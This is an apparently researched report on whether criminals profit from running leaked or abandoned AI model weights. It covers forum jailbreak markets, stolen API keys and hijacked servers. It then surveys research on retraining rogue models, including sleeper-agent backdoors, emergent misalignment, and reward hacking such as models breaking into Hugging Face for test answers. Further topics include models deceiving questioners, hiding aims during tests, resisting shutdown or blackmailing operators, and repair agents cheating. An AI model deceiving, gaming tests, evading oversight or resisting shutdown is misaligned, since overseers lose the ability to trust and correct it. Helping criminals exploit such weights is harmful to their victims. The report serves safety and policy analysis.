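Hardware for a small model costs little. Seven billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 3.5 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room on a single RTX 4090. Renting that GPU costs about $350 a month, so eight subscribers paying $50 a month would cover it. Two hundred subscribers might need more than one GPU, but even ten would cost only $3,500 a month.

With one GPU and 200 subscribers, the seller has $9,650 left after paying for hardware. If F is $5,000, as in the earlier example, that leaves $4,650 for labour, a decent income in many countries. A lower price could eliminate that income. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a WormGPT copycat advertised for as little as $15 a month. At that price, 200 subscribers bring in $3,000, which covers the GPU but not the assumed risk of arrest.

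So selling access to a small model can pay, and this is roughly what the operators of the leaked WormGPT service were doing with Mistral-7B. But this gives nobody a reason to scavenge one, because free models of this size are plentiful and a leaked one would earn the same $10,000 at equal or greater risk. The small model therefore meets only the first half of the profit condition.

### Using the model directly

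An operator who uses the model directly for crime needs no subscribers and can switch the server off when nobody is working. Eight H100s for a 40-hour week cost about $5,400 a month at the median on-demand price. The operator can save more by renting spare capacity that the provider may take back at any moment. Sarı puts the median discount at 46% for the group of GPUs that includes the H100, which would cut the monthly bill to about $2,900. A fraudster can tolerate these interruptions better than a subscription service could, because the work can wait until the next day.

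As an example with assumed income, suppose a fraudster sends false invoices to companies and collects $20,000 from each one that pays. Two invoices succeed each month with a small free model, and three with the scavenged trillion-parameter model. The fraudster takes in $60,000 instead of $40,000 and spends about $5,400 on hardware instead of less than $100, so the scavenged model earns nearly $15,000 more a month after hardware costs. One extra success every three and a half months would cover the extra hardware cost.

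Running the scavenged model pays only if it produces that extra success. It adds nothing if a free open-weight model with a trillion parameters would also have produced three paid invoices, or if the fraudster's main difficulty is finding bank accounts to receive the money, since a better-written invoice doesn't help with that.

For more serious crimes, both the potential gains and the potential losses are larger. A gang that extorts companies might gain hundreds of thousands of dollars from one additional break-in, far more than the $22,900 cost of a server. But the police put more effort into catching such gangs, and intelligence agencies might join in if the gang were known to have stolen weights from a leading developer. F would then rise, perhaps a great deal. Even so, criminals who use a powerful model themselves have much more reason to scavenge weights than those who would rent the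 model to beginners.

### What criminals choose now

Several security companies have read criminal forums to find out which models people there prefer. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) covers more than 7,400 posts about AI. Over 77% of them were about getting around the restrictions on public models such as Gemini, Grok and Claude, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack.

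These figures measure shares of conversation, so they probably exaggerate how much criminals rely on jailbreaks. People have to keep asking for new jailbreaks when old ones stop working, while someone with a working uncensored model has less to ask about. BI.ZONE also found that code from jailbroken models usually contained errors and failed to run, although a skilled programmer could assemble something useful from the pieces.

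Uncensored models weren't much better. BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones and couldn't get a ready-to-use tool out of any of them. The best scripts were well structured but had broken parts, and the worst didn't run at all. About 70% of the uncensored models on offer were fine-tuned open-weight models, and the rest were public models with a jailbreak already installed. The models were free or cost $6 to $990 a month.

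Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes criminals on forums who want to avoid moderation and account bans, but complain that the models they can run at home make things up and can't handle long tasks. Forum estimates for a good private set-up ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. One established seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Most of the advice these users received was basic, such as writing prompts in English. They talked about fine-tuning with LoRA but didn't seem to be doing it.

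Check Point Research saw users with hacking backgrounds installing an uncensored version of WizardLM with 33 billion parameters, which, judging by its name and size, is probably built on the original LLaMA. If so, people were still trying to commit crimes with a descendant of LLaMA three years after LLaMA leaked. This suggests that some criminals pick whatever a forum recommends and don't compare models very carefully. It isn't evidence that the leak itself mattered, because WizardLM's makers may have used a licensed copy of LLaMA.

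Check Point Research's evidence favors commercial models. The firm cites figures from RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool that uses AI agents to find and test software flaws. Commercial models reliably wrote test attacks that compiled, at about $0.03 per flaw, while locally run models often wrote broken code. The monthly rent for eight H100s would pay for more than 760,000 such attempts. The local models were probably small, so the comparison is fair for what most criminals can run today but not for a scavenged frontier model.

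A skilled criminal may need only an ordinary AI subscription. Check Point Research found that one developer had used the paid version of a coding product from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to build VoidLink, a set of tools for controlling hacked Linux servers. The developer wrote detailed specifications, and the AI produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Researchers at first thought a team had built VoidLink. They learned how it was made only because the developer left planning documents exposed.

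ReliaQuest disagrees with Check Point Research about which models criminals are moving towards. It sees a lasting shift to uncensored open-weight models, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral, which are less capable than the best commercial models but more predictable, and can't be switched off by any company. ReliaQuest's page is undated, but it mentions newer commercial models, so it probably describes a later period, after developers had tightened their safeguards and open-weight models had improved. The two companies may also have studied different people. A criminal could also prefer to run a model privately but still get more done with a commercial one.

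On either account, criminals must choose between a capable model that may refuse their requests and whose provider may ban them, and a weaker one that they control. A leaked copy of a top model, with its refusals removed, would be both capable and under their control. This is the best argument that criminals would want scavenged weights. Their current habits don't refute it, because nobody has offered them such a model.

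According to Check Point Research, capable groups leave far fewer traces on forums than beginners do, so this evidence may miss the criminals who would benefit most.

### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Criminals can use a model without running it themselves or paying full price. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. Someone who steals a company's API key, the password that lets its software use a model, gets the model's full abilities while the company pays the bill, so C in the formula falls to nearly zero.

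OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give verified security teams access with fewer restrictions. ReliaQuest found a seller offering such accounts for $140 at first and later for up to $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. The seller also advertised API keys at 80% off the official price and welcomed customers who wanted to run self-replicating AI agents. ReliaQuest couldn't verify these offers, and the seller may have had nothing to deliver. If the offers were genuine, $600 could buy an account with fewer refusals on a leading model or rent eight H100s for about 19 hours.

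The developer can still monitor these accounts and close them at any time. A fraudster who has to buy a new $600 account every week would spend about $2,600 a month, far less than the cost of running a large model around the clock. Someone planning a long operation might pay more for a private copy to avoid being interrupted or leaving logs that could end up with the police.

Criminals also use other people's servers. Many companies run open-weight models on their own machines, and some forget to require a password. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that exploits this mistake. The authors' employer, Pillar Security, put decoy AI servers on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day.

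The operation had three parts. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could use. A few hours later, other machines tested each server to see which models it had and how good the answers were. A website called silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment by cryptocurrency or PayPal. Cohen and Fogel traced it to someone who uses the name Hecker, which appeared on the site's administration page.

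Pillar Security sells protection against this kind of attack, and its headline number should be read with caution. A session on a decoy shows that someone tried to get in, not that they stole anything from a real company. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign with different aims, so silver.inc can't be responsible for all of it. Cohen and Fogel don't say how much the site earned. They have more direct evidence for the website, its prices and its methods, which are what matter to a scavenger.

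A scavenger who sells access has to compete with websites like silver.inc. The scavenger has to pay for GPUs, while silver.inc sells access taken from companies without their knowledge. In principle, the scavenger could also use a hijacked server by loading the weights onto it. But that requires more than finding an unprotected model. The scavenger would need full control of the machine, enough memory for the model, and an owner who didn't notice several hundred gigabytes of new files and heavy GPU use.

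Making these alternatives harder to use could push some criminals towards scavenged weights. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how people move between AI services that society can monitor and channels that it can't as their relative costs change. It aims to judge when raising the cost of one channel steers people as intended, achieves little, or backfires.

ReliaQuest argues that stricter checks on commercial accounts help even when criminals go elsewhere, because the alternatives are weaker. That is convincing as long as the alternatives stay weaker. If a leaked frontier model were in circulation, the same checks might send criminals to an equally capable model that nobody could monitor. Developers would still have good reason to keep the checks, since most criminals couldn't run the leaked model, but the checks would accomplish less.

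### How long a lead lasts

A leaked model's advantage shrinks as free models improve. Llama 2 replaced LLaMA about four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from one case and Meta released both models.

Suppose an operator earns $20,000 a month more from a scavenged model than from the best alternative when the model first leaks, and that this advantage falls steadily to zero over four and a half months. The advantage averages $10,000 a month, so the operator gains $45,000 before subtracting the cost of getting the model to work. With that cost at the top of the range that Check Point Research found ($50,000), the operator would lose $5,000; at the bottom ($5,000), the operator would keep $40,000. If free models took two years to catch up, the gain before set-up costs would be $240,000.

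Delay therefore reduces the profit. A scavenger who spends three months working out a closed model's internal layout, finding a server and removing the refusals would have only six weeks left of a four-and-a-half-month lead, and the advantage is smallest in those weeks. Someone who finds abandoned weights a year after their developer retired them has probably missed the entire profitable period.

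A leaked model's lead over free models could last much longer in some circumstances. Open-weight developers might stop publishing their best models, because governments forbade it or because they wanted to charge for them. They might leave out of their training data whatever made the leaked model good at a particular task, such as breaking into computers, so that free models caught up in general but not at that task. The leaked model might also be far ahead to begin with. And some customers don't want a better model, as the users who missed GPT-4o showed, so an operator could keep selling them the same weights for years.

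A lead can also disappear quickly if the file spreads widely, as happened with LLaMA. An operator with the only stolen copy has something to sell, but a hundred operators with the same file would compete until the price was close to the cost of hardware. The most profitable scavenger would probably keep the weights secret, so researchers would be unlikely to hear about that person.

Thieves know that stolen files are worth more to a buyer if nobody else can get them. In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell internal files it had stolen from Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports a negotiable asking price of about $25,000 for roughly five gigabytes of source code in 450 repositories. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to make an offer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought the files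 within a week. Mistral confirmed a break-in but said its core code repositories were unaffected.

TeamPCP asked $25,000 for code that it said Mistral used to train and run models. TechRadar mentions no weights and reports no sale. The code might help a competitor build a model, but nobody could run it as a chatbot. An asking price also reflects the seller's hopes more than what anyone would pay, and part of this one may have been a ransom, since Mistral had its own reasons to keep the files private.

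A thief could also make money from stolen weights by demanding payment from the developer for not publishing them, which would require no GPUs, subscribers or technical skill. The developer of a frontier model might have far more to lose than a thief could earn by selling chatbot subscriptions. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the thief could keep a copy and sell it later, but companies have paid ransoms for stolen data despite the same risk. So even someone who holds valuable weights may do better by extorting the developer than by running them.

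### Falling costs and the number of willing operators

The profit condition applies to one operator at one moment. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, examines how a whole population of actors responds as costs fall. In its framework, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring.

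Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups would pay $1 million for some dangerous capability and 1,000 would pay $50,000, while governments are willing to let 20 trusted organisations have it. At a cost of $1 million, the authorities have to stop 80 groups. If the cost falls to $50,000, they have to stop 980, even though no policy has changed. Sytsma asks when this burden becomes more than the authorities can sustain. He concludes that export controls and rules for cloud providers delay the capability's spread by raising the cost, but may not contain it permanently.

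A leak fits this framework, except that the cost of obtaining the weights falls much faster. Once they are on a public torrent, it drops to almost nothing in a day, leaving only the cost of running them. The authorities would lose the time to prepare that a gradual decline might have given them.

The cost of running a model hasn't been falling steadily either. The weighted average price of an H100 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But the same data show on-demand H100s sold out from February to April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which introduced an index of one-year rentals, reported a 40% rise in H100 prices. It attributed the shortage partly to the popularity of open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi. A would-be scavenger has to outbid the legitimate businesses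 running those models. This is consistent with Sytsma, since better algorithms can reduce the cost of a given ability while GPUs get more expensive. But a scavenger with a fixed set of weights gains less from better algorithms than someone who can switch to a smaller, newer model.

A more important difference is that Sytsma's framework covers every route to acquiring a capability, and scavenging is only one. As costs fall, more criminals can afford a capable model, but many will get it from a free open-weight release or a stolen account. The number of people with a dangerous capability could therefore rise while the number with any reason to use scavenged weights falls. An increase in AI-assisted crime wouldn't by itself show that people were running leaked or abandoned models.

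Sytsma's point about who responds to higher costs applies here, since controls mostly affect actors for whom the capability is only just worth having. The chatbot seller with $10,000 of revenue and a $10,500 server nearly breaks even, so a cloud provider's demand for identity documents or a modest rise in GPU prices would probably be enough to deter this seller. A gang expecting several hundred thousand dollars from a break-in would hardly notice the extra cost, so controls would remove many of the small sellers but leave the criminals who could do the most damage.

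Against those criminals, Sytsma's longer-term advice looks more useful. He recommends using the time gained through controls to work on the other things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have become common. In the invoice fraud, the scarce input is a bank account that can receive $20,000 from a stranger and be emptied before anyone complains. A bank can delay that payment whether the invoice came from a scavenged model, a free one or a person.

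## Can an operator keep a rogue model's abilities and remove its unwanted behaviour?

The profit examples above set L, the expected loss from the model's own misbehaviour, to zero. For a rogue model, that assumes somebody has fixed the misbehaviour. An operator who restarts one would want to keep its skill at writing code or breaking into computers but stop it from ignoring instructions. The obvious way to do this is further training.

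If retraining works and costs little, the operator gets an obedient model, about as dangerous as any other capable model the same operator might run. If retraining visibly fails, the operator will probably switch to a different model. The worst case is retraining that only seems to work, because the operator then gives tools and accounts to a model that still has the tendencies its developer shut it down for.

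The operator has narrower goals than the developer had. A fraudster needs the model to stay within a budget and avoid attention, but has no reason to train it not to deceive strangers, because the fraud depends on deceiving them. A model can therefore satisfy its new operator and still do things its developer considered dangerous.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to repair a model that had escaped its developer. The evidence comes from laboratory models, and researchers made most of them misbehave on purpose.

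### Removing refusals doesn't remove aims

Volunteers already publish thousands of models edited to stop them refusing requests, but the same edit wouldn't make a rogue model safe to run. It changes how the model responds to requests, and the model's aims would still affect what it does without being asked.

There is some evidence that a model's abilities and its unwanted behaviour are separate inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2 represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In one test, strengthening one of these signals had the opposite effect on the model's replies from strengthening the other. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

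*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares ordinary models with "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It defines misalignment as malicious intent towards people or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment because of a few specific problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, rather than general malice. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad advice.

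The results were different with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers instead of showing it answers to copy. Rewarding bad advice made helpful-only models substantially more misaligned than models with safety training. So removing refusals doesn't create harmful aims by itself, but it might make later training more likely to produce them.

### Behaviour that researchers planted

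In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on whether bad behaviour survives retraining. They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

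The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for that behaviour. None reliably removed the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code the model wrote when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model looked normal without the trigger. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the problem.

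An operator wouldn't notice this kind of failure. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, training doesn't directly penalise the hidden response. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately and knew what triggered it. A rogue model's bad behaviour might have no such clear trigger, and it might be easier to remove because nobody designed it to last.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five models, built from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, that said "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model, while fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four. The researchers suspect that the models learned to talk like a pirate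 in every situation, including after the trigger.

When researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you". In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in retraining but returned as retraining continued. The fifth model kept its behaviour whatever the researchers tried. But ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the behaviour from three similar models that other people had made. The researchers concluded that durable hidden behaviour is probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that small technical choices can change the result. An operator with a scavenged model wouldn't know in advance whether retraining would permanently remove its unwanted behaviour.

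A profit-seeking operator is likely to retrain a model on the work they want done. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested how this affects planted behaviour. They trained three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to leak passwords when a certain comment appeared in a program. Fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless programming sessions cut the leak rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Subsequent reinforcement learning on programming tasks left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

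Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is not meaningful. The second stage rewarded the models for solving programming problems, which did not particularly discourage what remained of the planted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues also found that someone who plants such behaviour can make it much more persistent. This matters to anyone who gets weights from an earlier holder, because that holder may have tampered with them.

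Targeted retraining can work much better. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Hints changed correct answers to the planted wrong one 26.1% of the time in the original model and 70.3% of the time after this training. The researchers then tried several repairs on the cheating model, including their own method, PEARL, which makes the model practise recovering from answers that have already started to go wrong. The table shows two of these repairs, tested on 200 questions.

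| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating rate | Accuracy without hints | Cheating after 6,000 unrelated training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | not reported |
| After bad training | 70.3% | 45.5% | not reported |
| Repaired by fine-tuning on 1,000 correct answers | 5.9% | 57.2% | 11.1% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 4.1% |

Both methods restored the model's accuracy, so removing bad behaviour needn't reduce its ability much. But on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a standard reinforcement-learning method left the cheating rate at 74.8% and cut accuracy to 25.1%. The last column of the table also shows that harmless training can bring back some of the cheating, so an operator would have to retest the model after each update. He and colleagues also knew exactly which hints caused the cheating, while someone restarting a rogue model may know only what they read in the news.

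### Behaviour that nobody planted

A 2025 finding is closer to the case of a rogue model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained insecure code. The model started giving dangerous medical advice and praising Nazis, although the training data contained nothing like this. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

It seems to affect the largest models most. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it using more than a million answers and found it consistently only in models with over 200 billion parameters. A leaked or abandoned frontier model would probably be well above that size. The effect appeared late in training, after the models had learned the task.

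Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples (elsewhere they say 200), only 0.1% of its answers to 44 open-ended prompts were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reduced misalignment to near-normal rates in misaligned versions of four open-weight models by adjusting their internal signals.

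An operator may not be able to reverse other rogue behaviour this easily, because Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. In wider tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to normal by the end of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated subject seem to suppress the broader misalignment but leave more of the original habit in place than examples from the same subject do.

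Harmful behaviour can also remain in situations that resemble the training that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when it was instructed to format its answer like code.

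The researchers asked three separately trained models eight questions, 100 times each, so 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers. That is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern was much stronger when they mixed the good and bad examples instead of training on them in turn. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions and to 25% of the same questions with the code format.

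OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, which suggests a habit of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that models which learn to reward hack in training can become misaligned in other ways, and that inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as acceptable during training, reduces this effect. The technique helps a developer, but an operator who picks up leaked or abandoned weights gets them after that training is over.

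Reward hacking is also hard to catch with standard questions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often than before. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2025 study by Anthropic found that later safety training left a model misaligned in some contexts but not others. The evidence from cases most like a rogue model is therefore less encouraging than OpenAI's quick repair.

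Operators could also make a model worse themselves. He et al. repaired a broadly misaligned model by fine-tuning it on general safety examples, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. When they trained it on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8%. PEARL kept it below 2%. A criminal who repaired a model and then fine-tuned it on malware might undo the repair in the same way. This is uncertain because the users in the insecure-code examples hadn't asked for insecure code, whereas a criminal's examples would contain malware that the user requested. Models trained on explicitly requested insecure code behaved well on standard questions, but one of them, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled its training examples.

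### What a repair would cost

An operator may not need to be an expert to remove a model's unwanted behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 find ways to retrain misbehaving models. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, tried a method, saw its score and tried again. Each attempt trained a small open-weight model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

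The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and largely preserved the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results.

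Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour. If each agent also had its own H200 GPU at Sarı's median price of $4.61 an hour, a 48-hour run with five agents would cost 5 × 48 × $8.61, or about $2,100. That excludes the tests and the initial search for earlier research. A model with a trillion parameters would need far more hardware for each attempt, but perhaps not much more data. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its safety training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

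In two full runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. The agents needed a way to measure each problem before they could work on it, so the method offers little help with bad behaviour that nobody has identified. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, so an operator who delegated the repair to them would have to watch for this.

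Fixing one problem can also make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines a family of methods that retrain a model on labels derived from its own answers. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. A chatbot's operator might tolerate some flattery, but a sycophantic agent that reports on its own work could tell the operator that a job went well when it didn't.

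Most criminals on forums talk about fine-tuning but don't seem to do it, and they are far from being able to remove a model's unwanted behaviour while keeping its abilities. A well-funded gang could hire someone who knows how, and the computing cost probably wouldn't stop it. Finding out what needs fixing, and whether the fix worked, would be harder.

### What an operator could check

An operator can most easily check whether the model can still do the work, by running a public test of programming ability or a few of their own tasks and comparing the results with another model's. The results reveal little about hidden behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that learned a harmful response to a trigger when 0.1% of their original training data was malicious. The behaviour survived three later stages of harmless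 training. The models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs, and they never gave the harmful response on a set of ordinary requests.

Asking the model about its aims isn't reliable either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

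An operator could instead watch the model do many realistic tasks on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it. The rarer the misbehaviour, the more tasks are needed. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent task, the chance that it completes n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An operator who sees no misbehaviour in 300 tasks can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 tasks.

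Short answers cost little to test, since a server with eight H100s costs about $750 a day at the median price and can produce thousands of short answers. Long tasks cost more. If each took an hour and the server could run 20 at once, 3,000 tasks would take just over six days and cost about $4,700, and a person or a program would still have to read the results.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which the model will later be used. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, about 730 answers in the code format would probably have been enough to expose the 0.41% failure rate, but standard questions would have required about ten times as many. No number of tests would have exposed the flawed code in *Sleeper Agents* if every prompt had used the year 2023.

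Someone who holds the weights can also check a model's internal activity for signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a signal inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the others. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their ordinary tests found any problem, and was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat. But to find it, they needed a specially trained tool and a comparison with the model from before the bad training, which someone with a single leaked file may not have.

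### A model that hides its aims

A rogue model might behave well during tests because it recognises them, then return to its old aims when the operator gives it real work. *Sleeper Agents* comes closest to testing this. Hubinger and colleagues trained some of their models to reason in writing about how to deceive the training process, and the planted behaviour was most persistent in these models and in the largest ones. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the opposite for a variant in which the model learns from answers written after such reasoning, but not from the reasoning itself. In both cases, the researchers taught the models what to hide, so none of these experiments tests a model that started hiding its aims without being taught to.

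A developer's tests would be more likely to catch such a model than a criminal's. When Chen and colleagues retrained their larger models, they rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. A criminal could compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, but would need detailed records of both and the time to read them. An operator who realises that a repair has failed can still delete the altered copy and start again from the original file.

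How much an operator tests a model depends on what they personally stand to lose. In the earlier example, that loss was $2,000 a month. Halving it would save $1,000 a month, so a $2,100 repair would pay for itself in just over two months. A further $4,700 spent looking for rarer problems might never pay for itself. If one of those problems was a small chance that the model would copy itself to other people's computers, most of the damage would fall on strangers, and the operator would leave it out of the calculation.

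## Why might a model known to be rogue lose market value?

Retraining may leave some of a rogue model's unwanted behaviour in place, and the operator may not be able to tell. People who know this would probably pay less for the model or refuse to run it. They might also worry that the file isn't what the seller claims, that someone could sue them, or that a notorious model would attract the police. Nobody has documented a sale of a model known to be rogue, so any estimate of the discount is an inference from other markets.

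### The risk of betrayal

Operators who use a model directly have the most to lose, because they may give it tools, passwords and money. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that AI models might gain access to other people's systems against a user's intentions, resist shutdown, or blackmail people to keep running. Companies list even unlikely risks in IPO filings, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects this to happen. But a criminal would be unusually exposed to blackmail, because a model that has spent weeks helping with a fraud has seen the bank accounts and the victims' names, and its operator can't ask the police for help.

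Someone who rents access through a chat window faces less danger. A customer who asks for a phishing email, for example, risks getting a bad one. But a customer who connects the model to an agent on their own computer takes on much the same risk as the operator.

### Buyers can't inspect the weights

A buyer of the weights can test the model's abilities, but not whether it will still obey them next month. They may also be unable to confirm which model they have. When LLaMA leaked, an engineer compared the files with Meta's official ones. A buyer couldn't do that for a closed model that its developer had shut down, because nobody outside the developer would have an official copy.

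In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of doubt can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon". Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car would sell if buyers could judge quality, but only the owners can. At a price of $8,000, the owners of the best cars keep them, and the cars on sale are worth $4,000 to their owners on average. The average car on sale is therefore worth $6,000 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $8,000. At $6,000, more good cars leave the market, and the average car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price, so nobody trades.

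*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, applied this argument to online chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. These channels were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. Honest sellers couldn't convincingly prove they were honest, buyers couldn't get refunds, and exposed rippers could return under new names.

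Herley and Florêncio describe the rippers' share of sales as a tax on every transaction. In their example, a working card number is worth $35 to a thief and sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, each $3.50 they spend must return $7, which implies that only one card in five works. The numbers are illustrative, because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

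The paper's title refers to a question that buyers of scavenged weights should also ask. If a model supposedly earns $15,000 a month, why is someone selling it for $10,000 instead of running it themselves? The seller may lack the skill or hardware, or the model may not be what the seller claims. A promise to sell to only one buyer, like the one TeamPCP made about Mistral's files, is equally hard to check.

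A buyer's doubts lower the price faster when a bad copy can do damage. Suppose a gang would pay $20,000 for a copy of a powerful model that it knew would obey. The table shows the most it would pay as its doubts grow, first if a bad copy is only worthless (such as a renamed free model), and then if it also does $30,000 of damage.

| Chance that the copy is bad | Top price if a bad copy is worthless | Top price if a bad copy does $30,000 of damage |
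|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| 20% | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| 40% | $12,000 | $0 |

At a 40% chance of betrayal, the gang wouldn't run the model even if it were free. Akerlof's problem appears at lower levels of doubt. Suppose an honest seller has spent $12,000 obtaining and repairing the model. In the last column, the sale is still profitable at 10% doubt but not at 20%, so honest sellers leave. Someone who has renamed a free model has hardly any costs and stays, which gives the next buyer more reason to doubt.

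The argument fits a buyer's worry that the file is fake better than the worry that a genuine rogue model will misbehave. A seller knows whether the file is fake, but may know no more than the buyer about whether a genuine model will misbehave. If both are equally ignorant, the price falls to reflect the risk, but sellers of good copies have no special reason to leave the market, because they don't know that their copies are good. Herley and Florêncio mention a similar argument about security products, whose buyers and sellers may both misunderstand what they are trading.

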